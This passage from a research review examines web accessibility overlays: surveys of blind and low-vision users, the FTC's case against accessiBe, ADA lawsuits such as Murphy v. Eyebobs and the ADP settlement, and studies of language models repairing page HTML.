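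Overlays are also best at the repairs that a small shop's owner could most easily make alone. WordPress, Wix and Squarespace all provide a box for each picture's alternative text, and the owner knows what each picture shows and why it is there. A menu that doesn't work with a keyboard is much harder for the owner to fix, and overlays often left such faults in place. These faults frequently come from a template that thousands of sites share, so the template's maker could fix them on all those sites by repairing the template once.

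If a site's owner won't repair it, visitors could use their own tool, which would also work on other sites. *From Struggle to Success* (2026) presents AskEase, an assistant that guides screen reader users through software step by step without changing the interface. The paper's review of earlier research describes overlays as offering quick, surface-level improvements that are often unreliable and can hide remaining barriers.

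Several vendors now say that a script alone is not enough. In *Overlays and Accessibility*, Paciello (2025), AudioEye's chief accessibility officer, writes that overlays often fail to address root problems, especially when companies market them as complete solutions. He recommends combining AI tools with human experts and fixes to the code. AudioEye also tells buyers that many users of assistive technology report interference from standalone overlays, and that detecting a fault is separate from fixing it. The company advertises that it detects up to 2.5 times more issues than other tools, but that figure does not measure how many it fixes. Eye-Able, a German vendor that sells auditing software and a settings menu, states that none of its products promises or enables automatic implementation of WCAG 2.2.

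These hybrid services differ from the products tested. When an expert writes the repairs, the script only delivers them. A description by someone who has looked at the scarf is as useful from an overlay as from the shop's own code, as long as the script loads and the shop doesn't change the photo. Hartman and Gorichanaz largely agree with AudioEye that people still have to test sites and develop most of the solutions.

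Adding experts also reduces the vendors' original advantage in speed and price, because someone has to check the site again whenever it changes. Kubesch measured only automatic changes, and Hartman and Gorichanaz drew conclusions only about automated overlays, so neither study shows how well a hybrid service works. A researcher could find out by planting faults in a new site, as Hartman and Gorichanaz did, and testing it with a keyboard and a screen reader once the vendor's experts have finished.

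## What blind and low-vision people report about overlays

Expert tests show which faults an overlay leaves on a page, but not whether a blind customer would finish an order or return to the site. Blind and low-vision people have described their experiences with overlays in an academic survey, the user study for Kubesch's master's thesis, and several polls. Most of what they report is unfavorable, but the strength of this evidence depends on who answered and what they were able to notice.

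### Why people stopped visiting sites

Makati, Tigwell and Shinohara (2024) surveyed 47 blind and low-vision people online and interviewed 12 of them for *The Promise and Pitfalls of Web Accessibility Overlays*. They recruited through disability organizations, including the National Federation of the Blind, rather than social media, to be more certain of reaching the right people. About 55% of the respondents had come across accessiBe, 45% AudioEye, 36% UserWay and 11% EqualWeb.

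Thirty-four respondents rated overlay features they had used. Three chose "very effective", seven "somewhat effective", eight "not very effective" and sixteen "not at all effective", so 71% gave a negative rating. Even if the 34 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points. The ten people who found the features at least somewhat effective are too many to dismiss.

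Twenty of the 47 respondents (43%) had stopped using some websites, or visited them less often, because of overlays. The most common reason was that the site had become less accessible than before, according to Shinohara's summary of the paper in *Alumni Spotlight* (2024), from CREATE, an accessibility research center at the University of Washington. Other people left because pages were slow or buggy, or because prompts kept interrupting them.

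Makati and colleagues also tested whether people visited sites less often after an overlay appeared. They found a significant fall (p = .028), but the result is fragile. Their test statistic (Z = 1.9) gives that p-value only in a one-sided test, which can detect only a fall. A two-sided test would give about .057, just above the usual cutoff of .05. The effect size is normally the test statistic divided by the square root of the number of people, so their value of 0.6 would mean the test included only about ten people, though tests of this type usually leave out anyone who reported no change.

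### Faults of the overlay and faults of the site

The survey also asked which problems people had met on sites with overlays.

| Problem | Share of the 47 respondents |
|---|---|
| Reading order or focus order wrong | 64% |
| Form fields with no label or the wrong one | 62% |
| Overlay's screen reader clashing with the person's own | 51% |
| Links missing or broken | 49% |
| Page not usable from the keyboard | 49% |

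Of the five problems, only the clash between screen readers is necessarily caused by the overlay. The other four are also common on sites without overlays, and a visitor who reaches an unlabeled field can't easily tell whether the overlay caused the problem or failed to fix it.

Some overlays clash with visitors' screen readers because they have a screen reader mode of their own that speaks the page aloud. A blind visitor usually has a screen reader running already, so two voices talk at once. The overlay may also take over keys that the visitor's screen reader uses to move around the page. Interviewees described competing voices, shortcuts that no longer worked and interruptions as they navigated. They found this especially frustrating on sites they could not avoid, such as utility companies' sites.

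*For blind internet users, business website accessibility fixes can be worse*, in the North Bay Business Journal, includes an account from Patrick Perdue, a blind radio enthusiast in New York. He regularly bought equipment from Ham Radio Outlet, whose site worked well with his screen reader. After the shop added accessiBe, his screen reader could no longer find the cart and checkout buttons. Images and buttons had incorrect labels, and he couldn't find the search box or the headings he relied on to navigate.

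Perdue's account is useful because he knew the site both before and after the overlay was added. But it is one customer's experience, and the shop may have made other changes at the same time. accessiBe declined to answer the newspaper's questions about specific criticisms. UserWay's chief operating officer, Lionel Wolberger, said his company had apologized for problems with its tools and worked to fix them.

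Some of the people Makati and colleagues interviewed had benefited from overlays, mainly by changing the font size or color contrast. Some also saw the appeal of a tool that could update many sites at once. But they thought companies bought overlays to meet legal requirements, and one said of disabled visitors, "We're not the customer."

Several interviewees took an overlay as a sign that the site underneath was probably inaccessible. That belief could account for some of the lost visits, because a person who hears an overlay's announcement may leave without trying the page. That person would then count as someone the overlay drove away, even if its repairs worked.

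### Ratings by how far people got with the overlay

Surveys rely on memory, so Kubesch studied people while they used websites with overlays. Her participants were 21 people with permanent visual impairments in the German-speaking countries, and she measured usability with questionnaires. She also interviewed two accessibility consultants and two representatives of overlay companies, according to Conffab's *The Impact of Web Accessibility Overlays* (2025).

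On average, the sites scored between "okay" and "good", below the range Kubesch treats as acceptable. She then split the scores by whether people never detected the overlay, detected it, interacted with it, or activated it. Usability scores were highest among people who never detected an overlay and dropped at each further step. Ratings of the overall experience followed a similar pattern.

About a third of the 21 participants never detected an overlay. (Kubesch gives 36%, which isn't a whole number of people.) Screen reader users heard one overlay's introduction in English, although the site and the overlay were in German. A participant with low vision saw a button with a stick figure but didn't know what it was for, and said "it is just a stick figure".

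People who did open the menus often found them overwhelming. Some overlays offered profiles that turned on several settings at once, and participants weren't sure whether to choose "blind" or "visually impaired", or what to do if more than one profile applied to them.

Participants had mixed views of the automatic changes. On the festival's press page, a screen reader originally announced each image download as "Link, Download". With the overlay on, it announced "Link, This Link Opens An Image Download". Some participants liked knowing what the link did, while others were annoyed by the longer phrase. The false headings that one overlay added were less welcome. "If I have one thousand headings, it doesn't really help me", one participant said.

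In a later version of her talk, Kubesch describes another barrier that the overlays did not fix. On the news page, each filter had a number beside it showing how many posts the filter would return. Sighted visitors could work out what the number meant from the layout, but screen reader users heard it with no explanation.

The overlays may not have caused the drop in usability. People who were already struggling with a site had more reason to open a menu for help, so their scores might have been low anyway. With 21 people spread over four levels, one or two unhappy participants could also noticeably shift an average. Accesibilidad en la Web's *¿Las capas de accesibilidad sirven para algo?* (2024) quotes the thesis abstract, which mentions a slight improvement among people who were unaware of the overlay. Kubesch's talk includes no score for the same sites without the overlay, so it is hard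 to say how large that improvement was.

### What people want to use in future

Kubesch asked her participants how they would like to navigate websites in the future. Eleven wanted to keep using their browser or system settings and their own assistive technology, and six wanted to add an overlay to those. One wanted to use only an overlay, but had never noticed one on any of the test sites. Another was unsure, and two declined to comment.

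One of the six imagined using an overlay on a hotel's computer, which would not have their own settings, although they expected it to be hard to use. Another would take the trouble to learn an overlay on a site they used often, but not to look up a single fact.

Kubesch suspects that some of this goodwill comes from the setting. People who volunteer for accessibility research tend to be positive about it, and they rate a new idea more kindly when their answers aren't anonymous. A mailing-list survey probably has the opposite bias, because people with complaints have the most reason to respond.

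Blind and low-vision people's reluctance to use overlays doesn't seem to come from a general dislike of automated help. WebAIM surveyed 1,780 people in July and August 2026 for its *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026). Sixty percent commonly used AI to describe images, 41% used it for guidance through an online task, and only 8% reported no such use of AI. A blind shopper who asks an AI program about a scarf chooses when to ask and can ask a follow-up question. An overlay adds its description without being asked, and the shopper doesn't know that a program wrote it.

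### Why people mostly notice overlays that fail

Suppose an overlay removes all three barriers on the wool shop's page, and a blind shopper hears the description, types a number and buys the scarf. Text from an overlay looks the same in the accessibility tree as text from the developer, so the shopper would credit the shop, if anyone.

If an overlay starts reading the page in a second voice, or its button interrupts a shopper, the shopper can easily tell that the overlay caused the problem. Anyone who later fills in a survey about overlays will remember that visit and not the successful one, so surveys based on memory probably understate how often automatic repairs work. Makati and colleagues collected ratings from people who had used an overlay's features, so those ratings may also reflect the menus more than the repairs that run unprompted.

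Some failures also go unnoticed. When an overlay described the festival's drawing of an ear as a cat's face, a blind visitor might have found the cat odd but had no easy way to check. If an overlay hides a line of text by mistake, a screen reader user won't know the line exists. The people in Kubesch's study who never detected an overlay gave the best ratings, but the page may have misinformed them without their knowing.

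### Practitioners and polls

WebAIM asked web accessibility practitioners to rate the effectiveness of "overlays, plugins, or widgets" that automate accessibility changes (*Survey of Web Accessibility Practitioners #3 Results*, 2021). Of the 676 who answered, 3% chose "very effective", 28% "somewhat", 32% "not very" and 37% "not at all". Respondents with disabilities, who made up 29% of the sample, were only slightly more negative.

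The survey is large, but many respondents were giving a professional opinion, not describing their own visits to websites. Nearly half were accessibility consultants, experts or leads, whose work overlay vendors promise to replace. Respondents with disabilities were more likely than the others to hold such jobs, so their answers don't separate disabled users' views from the profession's. WebAIM also doesn't break the ratings down by type of disability, and only 38% of the disabled respondents called themselves very proficient with a screen reader.

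Daniel Houle runs Azuro Digital, an agency that sells accessible web design as an alternative to overlays. He polled readers of the American Council of the Blind's newsletter, and 30 fully blind and 12 partially blind people replied. In *Study Reveals*, Houle reports that 18 called overlays very harmful, 12 called them moderately harmful, and 11 said they had no impact or mixed effects. One person chose "very helpful", and nobody chose "moderately helpful".

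| Who answered | What they judged | Negative answers |
|---|---|---|
| Makati and colleagues: 34 blind and low-vision people | Effectiveness | 71% |
| Houle: 42 blind and partially blind people | Harm or help | 71% |
| WebAIM: practitioners with disabilities | Effectiveness | 72% |
| WebAIM: all practitioners | Effectiveness | 69% |

The close match is partly a coincidence, since "not very effective" is a much milder judgment than "moderately harmful". The agreement is still some evidence that the result doesn't depend on a single questionnaire. But all of these polls share a bias, because people chose whether to respond, and those with strong opinions about overlays were probably the most likely to do so.

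The web agency Americaneagle.com promoted a larger survey, with 84 questions, in Reddit communities for disabled people and received 1,284 responses, many of them incomplete. *Unpacking the Web Accessibility Survey Results* reports that more than half of the respondents couldn't name the overlays they had encountered. Screen reader users complained of "double talk", their term for hearing the overlay and the screen reader speak at once. Others reported crashes and slow pages. Some liked particular features, such as a line that helps readers keep their place in the text.

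Many respondents also blocked overlays, sometimes through an ad blocker that did it automatically. Someone who blocked an overlay several years ago can describe only the product as it was then. If vendors have since improved their repairs, the people most annoyed by the early versions are the least likely to know.

### Who is missing, and what a better test would look like

Nearly all of this evidence is about people who are blind or have low vision. Makati and colleagues, Kubesch, and Houle studied only these people. Americaneagle.com also reached communities for people with autism and cerebral palsy, but its summary doesn't give their views on overlays separately. WebAIM's 2026 survey didn't ask about overlays, and only 1.9% of its respondents had a motor disability and 3% a cognitive or learning disability.

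This gap matters because overlays affect people in different ways. If an overlay adds a keyboard script to the shop's "Add to cart" `<div>`, sighted shoppers who can't use a mouse benefit most, and a reading line may help someone with dyslexia. A menu of colors and text sizes does nothing for a deaf visitor who needs captions on a video. The surveys therefore give good reason to distrust overlays as a service for screen reader users, but very little information about anyone else.

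The respondents may not be typical of blind people. The people Makati and colleagues interviewed were comfortable with technology and may have held stronger opinions than most. In WebAIM's 2026 survey, 58% of respondents rated themselves advanced screen reader users. Someone who lost their sight last year and is just learning to use a screen reader has fewer settings for an overlay to disrupt, but also fewer ways to work around the problems it causes.

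In a stronger test, people would complete the same tasks on the same site with the overlay on and off, in random order, while a researcher recorded whether they succeeded and how long they took. Hiding the overlay's button would keep participants from knowing which version they had and test the automatic repairs separately from the menu. A second round with the button visible could test the menu.

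Researchers have already used similar designs to test other tools. In *From Struggle to Success*, 12 screen reader users tried unfamiliar computer tasks with AskEase, an assistant that is not an overlay, and with their usual sources of help. They completed more tasks with AskEase and found the work less demanding. In *LLM-Driven Optimization of HTML Structure to Support Screen Reader Navigation* (2025), 15 screen reader users compared three versions of one shopping site. Both studies had fewer participants than Kubesch's, so a direct comparison of a site with and without an overlay would not need many more people than she recruited.

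## Lawsuits, settlements and the case against accessiBe

A disabled customer who can't use a website can also sue its owner. In the United States, plaintiffs have filed thousands of such suits, some against companies that had installed an overlay. Overlay vendors have faced legal action too, most importantly from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising.

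### Three legal questions

Suppose the wool shop's owner buys an overlay after reading that it makes any website compliant with WCAG. The overlay describes the photo and labels the quantity field correctly, but doesn't change the "Add to cart" `<div>`. A blind shopper whose screen reader can simulate a mouse click buys the scarf. The page still fails WCAG at Level A because the control doesn't work with a keyboard, so the vendor's claim was false. A sighted shopper who can't use a mouse can't buy the scarf and might sue, even though the blind shopper had no trouble buying it.

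| Question | Who usually raises it | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Could this person use the site? | A disabled visitor, against the site's owner | Barriers that denied equal access |
| Does the site meet WCAG? | Officials, or the parties to a settlement | Failures of particular success criteria |
| Did the vendor tell the truth? | The FTC or the vendor's customers | Claims that were false or had no evidence behind them |

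News reports about overlays often treat a vendor's exaggerated claims and a customer's exclusion as the same issue. A vendor can exaggerate even if no particular customer is shut out, and a shop can settle a blind customer's lawsuit without anyone examining the vendor's claims.

### How US disability law applies to websites

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) dates from 1990 and does not mention the internet. Title II covers state and local governments. Title III requires businesses open to the public to give disabled people "full and equal enjoyment" of their goods and services.

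The complaint in *Murphy v. Eyebobs* (2021), which lawyer Lawrence Fisher filed for a blind shopper, sets out how plaintiffs apply Title III to websites. Justice Department regulations require businesses to provide aids that let disabled people communicate effectively, and the department lists accessible electronic technology among those aids. The department has said since 1996 that Title III covers websites. In 2019 the Supreme Court declined to review an appeals court's decision that Title III covered the Domino's Pizza website and app.

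That is one side's account. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the ADA covers businesses with no physical premises, and no federal rule tells private businesses which technical standard to meet. The complaint quotes a 2018 letter in which the department confirmed that the ADA applies to businesses' websites, but it omits the letter's statements that businesses had flexibility in how they complied and that failing a voluntary technical standard did not necessarily mean breaking the law.

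The Department of Justice's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2023) proposed technical requirements for state and local government websites and apps, and the final rule adopted WCAG 2.1 Level AA. The department later postponed the compliance deadlines, and the first is now in April 2027.

In its 2022 guidance on web accessibility, the department describes automated checkers and overlays as potentially helpful tools that need careful use. It warns that a "clean" report "does not necessarily mean everything is accessible", and adds that a report with a few errors does not necessarily mean there are barriers. It recommends a manual check alongside the automated one.

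### What accessiBe promised

accessiBe has sold its overlay, accessWidget, since 2019. Most customers buy the standard plan, which costs $49 a month or $490 a year for a site with fewer than 1,000 pages.

The FTC's *Complaint* collects accessiBe's advertising from its website, videos and social media. The company claimed that one line of code made a site meet 30% of WCAG's requirements immediately, through the settings menu, and that its AI handled the other 70% within 48 hours. It said the AI would then rescan the site every 24 hours and repair any new problems. In a March 2020 Facebook post, it told site owners that they could "automatically comply with the WCAG 2.1 at the AA level".

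These claims go far beyond what software can detect, let alone repair.

Some of the advertising looked like independent journalism. In September 2020 the design site Webdesigner Depot published a favorable review of accessiBe. According to the FTC, accessiBe had paid $1,900 for it and approved the text. The review initially disclosed no connection between the companies. After readers objected, the site added a note in small print at the end. accessiBe also paid $850 for an article on another design site, asked some publishers to leave out the word "sponsored", and hired a marketing company to push criticism further down Google's search results.

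### What the FTC found on customers' sites

The FTC notified accessiBe of its investigation in November 2022. The agency did not name the complainants, but one was Haben Girma, a deafblind lawyer and author, according to the Law Office of Lainey Feingold's *Beware of AI Accessibility Promises* (2025).

The FTC based its case on manual testing of sites that used accessWidget, because no automated tool can determine by itself whether a site is accessible. Its complaint describes faults in most of the basic parts of a page:

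- **Images.** Pictures of filet mignon and bison had descriptions such as "Brown bread on white ceramic plate" and "gluten-free item". One online bookstore's featured books were hidden from screen readers altogether.
- **Menus and tabs.** On a restaurant's site, a screen reader announced that the dessert tab was selected while the page showed appetizers. Some buttons gave the wrong state for menus that open and close.
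- **Headings and tables.** Some headings were incorrect, and some tables had badly coded headers, so a blind reader heard the figures without learning which column they belonged to.
- **Forms.** A mortgage calculator showed a down payment of 20%, but a screen reader read the field as "text". Some reservation forms trapped keyboard users in one month of the calendar.

Many of these faults would survive an ordinary scan, including the bread description and the wrongly announced dessert tab.

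The FTC's most damaging allegation is that accessiBe's own testers manually checked sites that used accessWidget and found errors on nearly all of them, including problems with menus, tables and image descriptions. The FTC doesn't give the number of sites or the severity of the errors. If the allegation is right, accessiBe had evidence against its advertising.

The complaint refers to "a number of instances" but gives no failure rate for the sites that the FTC tested, and it doesn't compare sites with the overlay on and off. The FTC needed neither, because accessiBe had claimed that its product made any website compliant. The FTC treats a site as noncompliant if it fails a single relevant A or AA criterion, so a few failing sites were enough to contradict the claim. The FTC also only had to show that accessiBe lacked evidence for its claims. The case is therefore strong evidence about the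 advertising but weaker evidence about how much the overlay helps or harms an average site.

### The order

accessiBe agreed to settle in January 2025, and the FTC accepted the proposed settlement by five votes to none. A new administration took office that month, but the commission, by then with only three members, approved the final version 3-0 in April, according to the FTC.

The FTC's *Decision and Order*, dated April 21, 2025, required accessiBe to pay $1 million. For 20 years, the company may not claim that an automated product can make any website compliant with WCAG, or keep it compliant as its content changes, unless the company has competent and reliable evidence, meaning objective tests by qualified people using methods their profession accepts. accessiBe also has to disclose paid connections with reviewers and keep any evidence that contradicts its claims.

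The FTC concluded only that it had "reason to believe" accessiBe had broken the law, and the company neither admitted nor denied the allegations. accessiBe could again claim that its products make sites compliant if it had the evidence, although that would be hard to produce while no software can judge most of the criteria. Critics have sometimes overstated this outcome. Feingold, a disability rights lawyer, writes that the FTC found that accessiBe had broken the law and that the company can't claim its products make any site compliant.

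The order is also narrower than its publicity might suggest. It doesn't require accessiBe to change its software or any customer to remove it, and it doesn't bind other vendors. The $1 million may pay for refunds to people who bought the overlay, but none of it is for disabled visitors. accessiBe's home page once advertised 167,743 customers. If the FTC divided the money equally among that many buyers, each would get about $6.

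The payment was the main point of dispute. Roselli, in *FTC Catches up to #accessiBe*, calls it a pittance because reports put the company's 2024 revenue at $51.3 million. He argues that other vendors could treat a similar sum as a cost of doing business. The FTC (2025) told people who had asked for more that the order provided "comprehensive relief overall". Future violations could cost more, since each carries a civil penalty of up to $51,744 and a company that runs many advertisements could commit many of them. These penalties will deter violations only if the FTC keeps monitoring compliance.

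One part of the complaint divided the commissioners. A subscription to accessWidget covers one web domain, but many shops send customers to another company's domain to pay. The FTC faulted accessiBe for failing to disclose this limit clearly, and the order requires it to do so. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) supported the deception charge but took no position on whether the ADA or WCAG makes a site's owner responsible for those outside pages, which may be the question that matters most to a blind customer who fills a cart and then can't pay.

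### Murphy v. Eyebobs

Anthony Hammond Murphy, a legally blind man from Erie, Pennsylvania, uses the JAWS screen reader on a computer and VoiceOver on an iPhone. In January 2021 he sued Eyebobs, an online eyewear shop that had installed accessiBe.

Murphy's complaint describes four barriers, with a video of each. Screen reader users who opened the site's accessibility statement and then closed the overlay's interface could not tab forward or back. Two pop-up windows, offering a 10% discount and a free cleaning kit, appeared while the screen reader stayed on the page behind them. Screen readers also skipped the star ratings on products.

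If the videos show what Murphy's lawyer says, the overlay caused the first barrier and failed to repair the others. Three of the four barriers appear only when the page changes, which most checkers don't test.

Murphy's lawyer attached a report by Groves, who ran automated tests on an average of 20 pages from each of 50 sites that used accessiBe. Every page had errors, and the median site had 124 issues per page. Groves concluded that the sites of accessiBe's customers were "neither better nor worse than the broader Web as a whole".

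That comparison is weaker than it looks because Groves was providing evidence for one side and gave no figures for the previously tested sites he used as a baseline. Companies might also buy an overlay because their sites are unusually inaccessible, in which case an average result afterward could mean that the overlay had helped. His examples of individual failures, such as inaccurate image descriptions that accessiBe wrote or left in place, are better evidence that the product could not deliver full compliance.

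The complaint also quotes accessiBe's terms of service, which warned that installing the product "cannot guarantee that claims will not arise". Customers had to waive any claims against the company.

Murphy and Eyebobs settled. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania's *Memorandum Opinion on Plaintiffs' Motion to Certify Class for Settlement Purposes* lists the main terms. Eyebobs had to make the US part of its site accessible within 24 months, audit the site, train staff and hire an accessibility consultant. In return, blind and visually impaired screen reader users across the country gave up their right to seek a court order over the site's accessibility. Murphy received $1,000.

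Murphy's complaint asked for a site that gave blind people "substantially equivalent ease of use", checked by user testing every three months. The settlement instead measured success against WCAG 2.1, without giving a conformance level. Ken Nakata, an accessibility lawyer, criticizes that omission in Equal Entry's *The Infamous Eyebobs Web Accessibility Lawsuit*. He also wonders how a company of about 35 people would carry out a plan that seemed suited to a multinational corporation.

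Nakata was not very excited by the case, because the judge had only approved an agreement between the two sides, without deciding whether Eyebobs had broken the law or whether the overlay worked. The judge's summary of the settlement terms doesn't mention the overlay. But the suit did help people who use the site. When Equal Entry, an accessibility consultancy, tried the site afterward with a screen reader, the screen reader announced the pop-up and the star ratings. However, the legal notice about the settlement was an inaccessible PDF.

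### The ADP settlement

Blind employees at the LightHouse for the Blind in San Francisco had trouble using ADP's payroll and human resources software. Their lawyers sued ADP in state court in September 2020, and ADP moved the case to federal court that December, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The two sides then paused the case to negotiate and reached an agreement in October 2021.

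ADP was using AudioEye's overlay when the LightHouse sued. The Law Office of Lainey Feingold's *HR and Payroll Software Leader ADP to Enhance Product Accessibility* (2021) quotes their agreement, which names AudioEye and accessiBe and states that overlays like theirs "will not suffice to achieve Accessibility". ADP agreed to fix its web and mobile products to meet WCAG 2.1 level AA.

According to Disability Rights Advocates, the nonprofit that represented the plaintiffs in *LightHouse for the Blind and Visually Impaired v. ADP TotalSource*, ADP later hired an expert to find the barriers and then fixed them, so that screen reader users could record their hours, view their pay and enroll in benefits. Employees have to do these tasks, and many would not want a colleague to see the details while helping.

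The clause is a term in a contract, though it is often quoted as if a court had ruled against overlays. It begins "For the purpose of this Agreement", so it binds only ADP and the plaintiffs. It also refers to the products vendors sold at the time. Still, ADP, a large company that had paid for an overlay, accepted in writing that it would have to repair its own software, which suggests that it didn't expect to win the case by relying on the overlay.

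### Does an overlay keep a site's owner out of court?

The Eyebobs and ADP cases both ended in agreements, so neither produced a ruling on whether an overlay can defeat a claim. Settlements often state that they decide nothing, as in the decree quoted in Justia's *Weekes v. MerchNow, LLC*, in which the company admitted none of the allegations and the court made no finding of liability. A judge would probably look at whether the plaintiff could use the site, so an overlay might help the defense, but only if it removed the barriers.

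UsableNet, which sells accessibility services, tracks lawsuits against companies that had an overlay or similar widget. It counted more than 400 such companies by the end of 2021, more than 1,000 in 2024 alone, and 119 in May 2025. Feingold cites these figures as evidence that overlays don't protect their buyers from lawsuits.

Lawsuits against companies with overlays show that an overlay doesn't guarantee protection from being sued. Determining whether overlays raise or lower that risk would also require knowing how many companies have them and how often plaintiffs sue similar companies without them. Access * Ability's *The ADA lawsuit settlement involving an accessibility overlay* (2023) puts the number of sites with overlays in the hundreds of thousands. If there were only 167,743, the number of customers that accessiBe advertised, a thousand suits in a year would affect about 0.6% of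 them.

The rate for comparable sites without overlays is harder to estimate. Only about 2% of all desktop sites have an overlay, but plaintiffs often sue online shops, which may also be more likely than other sites to buy one. Some companies probably install an overlay after a lawyer threatens to sue, so the threat can lead to the overlay rather than the reverse.

Accessibility.com counted 160 federal accessibility lawsuits in October 2026 and attributed 97% of them to repeat plaintiffs. A few law firms file most of the suits. Part of the reason is that private plaintiffs can win a court order and lawyers' fees under Title III, but not damages, so few people have a financial reason to sue over a single bad experience. Some plaintiffs add state claims that allow damages, as in a class action against the clothing company Fashion Nova under California law.

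A repeat plaintiff may still have met a real barrier. Murphy had sued other companies, and in his complaint he defends the practice by quoting a judge who considered it "entirely appropriate" for a disabled person to test whether businesses comply. The Justice Department has acknowledged that it can't investigate every business and that private plaintiffs play an important part in enforcing the law.

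But repeat filing makes lawsuit counts a poor measure of how accessible sites are. A firm that files dozens of similar complaints could easily find its targets with an automated checker. Where firms do this, an overlay that clears detected errors could reduce the risk of a suit without helping blind customers. An overlay's button could also increase that risk by drawing attention to a site with known problems. The counts can't show which effect is larger.

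Some companies use settlements to ward off further suits. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2024) quoted a lawyer who said a proposed decree would "serve as a shield" against other plaintiffs with similar claims. How much such a settlement helps disabled users depends on the repairs it requires. Fashion Nova's proposed settlement required changes only "as needed", and Mondaq's *DOJ Throws Wrench Into Proposed ADA Website Accessibility Class Settlement* reports that the Justice Department opposed it.

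Customers can also sue the vendor. Roselli lists Feingold's July 2024 report of a class action against accessiBe. A suit by customers, like the FTC's case, is about what the vendor told them, and the waiver in accessiBe's terms of service could hinder it. Customers who won might recover their subscription fees, but their sites would still need repairs.

### The European Accessibility Act

The European Accessibility Act has applied since June 28, 2025. It covers consumer services such as online shops, banking and e-books, including those that companies outside the European Union sell there. Service businesses with fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in annual turnover or assets are exempt.

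The Act requires websites to follow the same four principles as WCAG, and most organizations rely on EN 301 549 to show that theirs do. National authorities enforce the Act, and penalties differ between countries. accessiBe's price list, an exhibit in the FTC case, listed the Act among the laws its plans covered, but the Act gives overlays no special status. A company has to explain to the public how its service meets the requirements, and it remains responsible for the service whichever tool it buys.

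## What language models do when asked to repair a page

A company that has to fix its own code, as ADP agreed to do, can now use a language model for much of the work. Most studies of these repairs use an automated checker to judge whether they worked. A few researchers have used other methods, such as a project's own tests or a screen reader, and have mostly rated the repairs less favorably.

### Scan, patch, scan again

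In the usual procedure, a program scans a page with a checker, sends the faulty code and the error report to a language model, puts the model's corrected code in place, and scans again. AccessGuru, a program by Fathallah and colleagues, works like this:

1. Axe-core lists the page's violations. AccessGuru scores each one from 1 to 5, based on axe-core's impact rating.
2. AccessGuru writes a separate prompt for each violation. It tells the model to act as an accessibility expert and includes the faulty elements, the page's address and subject, and the relevant part of WCAG. For a contrast error, it adds the colors that the browser displays.
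3. The model returns corrected HTML between two markers, so that AccessGuru can cut the code out of the reply.
4. AccessGuru scans the new code and accepts it if no violations remain.
5. Otherwise it tells the model what is still wrong and asks once more. It then keeps the version with the lowest total score, which may be the original.

On the wool shop's page, the model would be asked to fix the photo and the quantity field, but not "Add to cart". Axe-core returns only the `<input>` element for an unlabeled field, and the word "Quantity" is outside that element. A model that receives only `<input type="text">` and the shop's URL has to guess what the field is for, and `aria-label="Text field"` would pass the second scan as easily as the correct name.

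### Repairing one error at a time

Language models fixed nearly all the errors in an early test, but only about half in tests on a wider range of pages. In 2023, Othman, Dhouib and Al Jabor used ChatGPT on 39 detected errors from two airline websites, and it fixed 37, according to Aljedaani and Mollik. When Fathallah and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same style of prompt for 250 errors, it fixed 123. In a software engineering course that Aljedaani and two other researchers studied, ChatGPT 3.5 fixed slightly under half the errors on students' websites.

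AccessGuru did much better on the same 250 errors. With a January 2024 version of GPT-4, it fixed 204 and cut the average violation score by 84%. Without the second attempt, it fixed 184. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model from 2023, fixed 200 with the same procedure.

All three models in this part of the study could read only text, so if a photo had no description, the model had to write one without seeing the photo, based on the code and the page's address. The second scan determined what counted as fixed, and axe-core accepts any text as a description, so the 204 fixes may include wrong descriptions.

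Fathallah and colleagues used a stricter test for another 55 errors, in which a name or description was present but useless, such as `alt="image"`. They gave these errors to models that accept images as input, and two people with five years' experience in web development and accessibility judged the corrections. The judges accepted 53 of GPT-4's 55 corrections, which is good evidence that a model can write text that helps people, at least when it is given the image.

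The model had more trouble with links. Three developers corrected the same 55 errors, and the model's link texts were among the corrections that differed most from theirs. The model couldn't open linked files, so it couldn't turn "Click here" into "Download quarterly report" when it had only the file name `rep123.pdf`.

The older prompting methods sometimes led a model to delete a faulty element instead of repairing it. In one case, a model received a snippet with sixteen elements and returned nine. Deleting a photo that has no description also removes the error, so a rescan would give the same result as if the photo had been repaired. Fathallah and colleagues read the replies by hand and counted incomplete ones as failures. An automatic pipeline would need another safeguard.

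A good repair can have side effects. In the paper's worked example, the model improves a picture-only button by naming it "Subscribe to Vitamin Newsletter", but it also shortens the button's class, the label that a site's styles and scripts use to find it, from `subscribe-button` to `subscribe`. If the site's script looks for the old class, the button stops working for everyone, and a scan of the snippet wouldn't reveal the problem.

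### Repairing whole pages

AccessGuru corrects snippets but doesn't yet put them back into the page. In *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair*, Oyelayo, Abushaqra and colleagues (2026) had Kimi K2.5, a model Moonshot AI released in January 2026, rewrite entire pages. They started with 331 faulty pages from AccessGuru's collection. Axe-core found errors on 308 of them (93%), and the model repaired those 308.

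The researchers compared two methods. In one, Kimi got a single attempt at each page. In the other, a program tested each attempt and let Kimi try up to three times. An attempt passed if axe-core reported fewer violations than before, the HTML was valid, and the page's structure was still close to the original.

| Result | One attempt | Up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with fewer detected errors | 80.2% | 80.2% |
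| Pages with no detected errors left | 25.7% | 23.7% |
| Detected errors per page (3.98 before) | 1.68 | 1.71 |
| Pages that kept their structure | 68.2% | 69.5% |
| Cost per page | $0.016 | $0.024 |

Four out of five pages improved, and the average number of detected errors fell by more than half, for less than two cents a page. Most of the errors axe-core reports are real barriers, so disabled visitors would probably find many of these pages easier to use. But about three quarters of the pages still had at least one detected error.

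The share of pages free of detected WCAG errors may be higher than 26%, because the most common fault, found on 217 pages, was content outside landmark regions such as `<nav>` and `<main>`. Deque treats this as a lapse in good practice rather than a WCAG failure.

The structure figure is harder to interpret. About 30% of the repairs noticeably changed the page's tree of elements, but some good repairs do that too. Wrapping loose content in a `<main>` element changes the tree, and it is the correct fix for the most common fault. But deleting one button from a very long page would hardly affect the measure.

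The errors that Kimi introduced are more worrying. It put `aria-hidden` on containers that held working controls, gave buttons the role of radio buttons without grouping them, and used the same id for several elements. Oyelayo and colleagues conclude that the model repairs single elements well but fails at rules about the whole document, such as heading order. Their method may have contributed to these errors, because their program shortens each page by removing scripts and style rules, so Kimi probably had to repair controls without access to the code that runs them.

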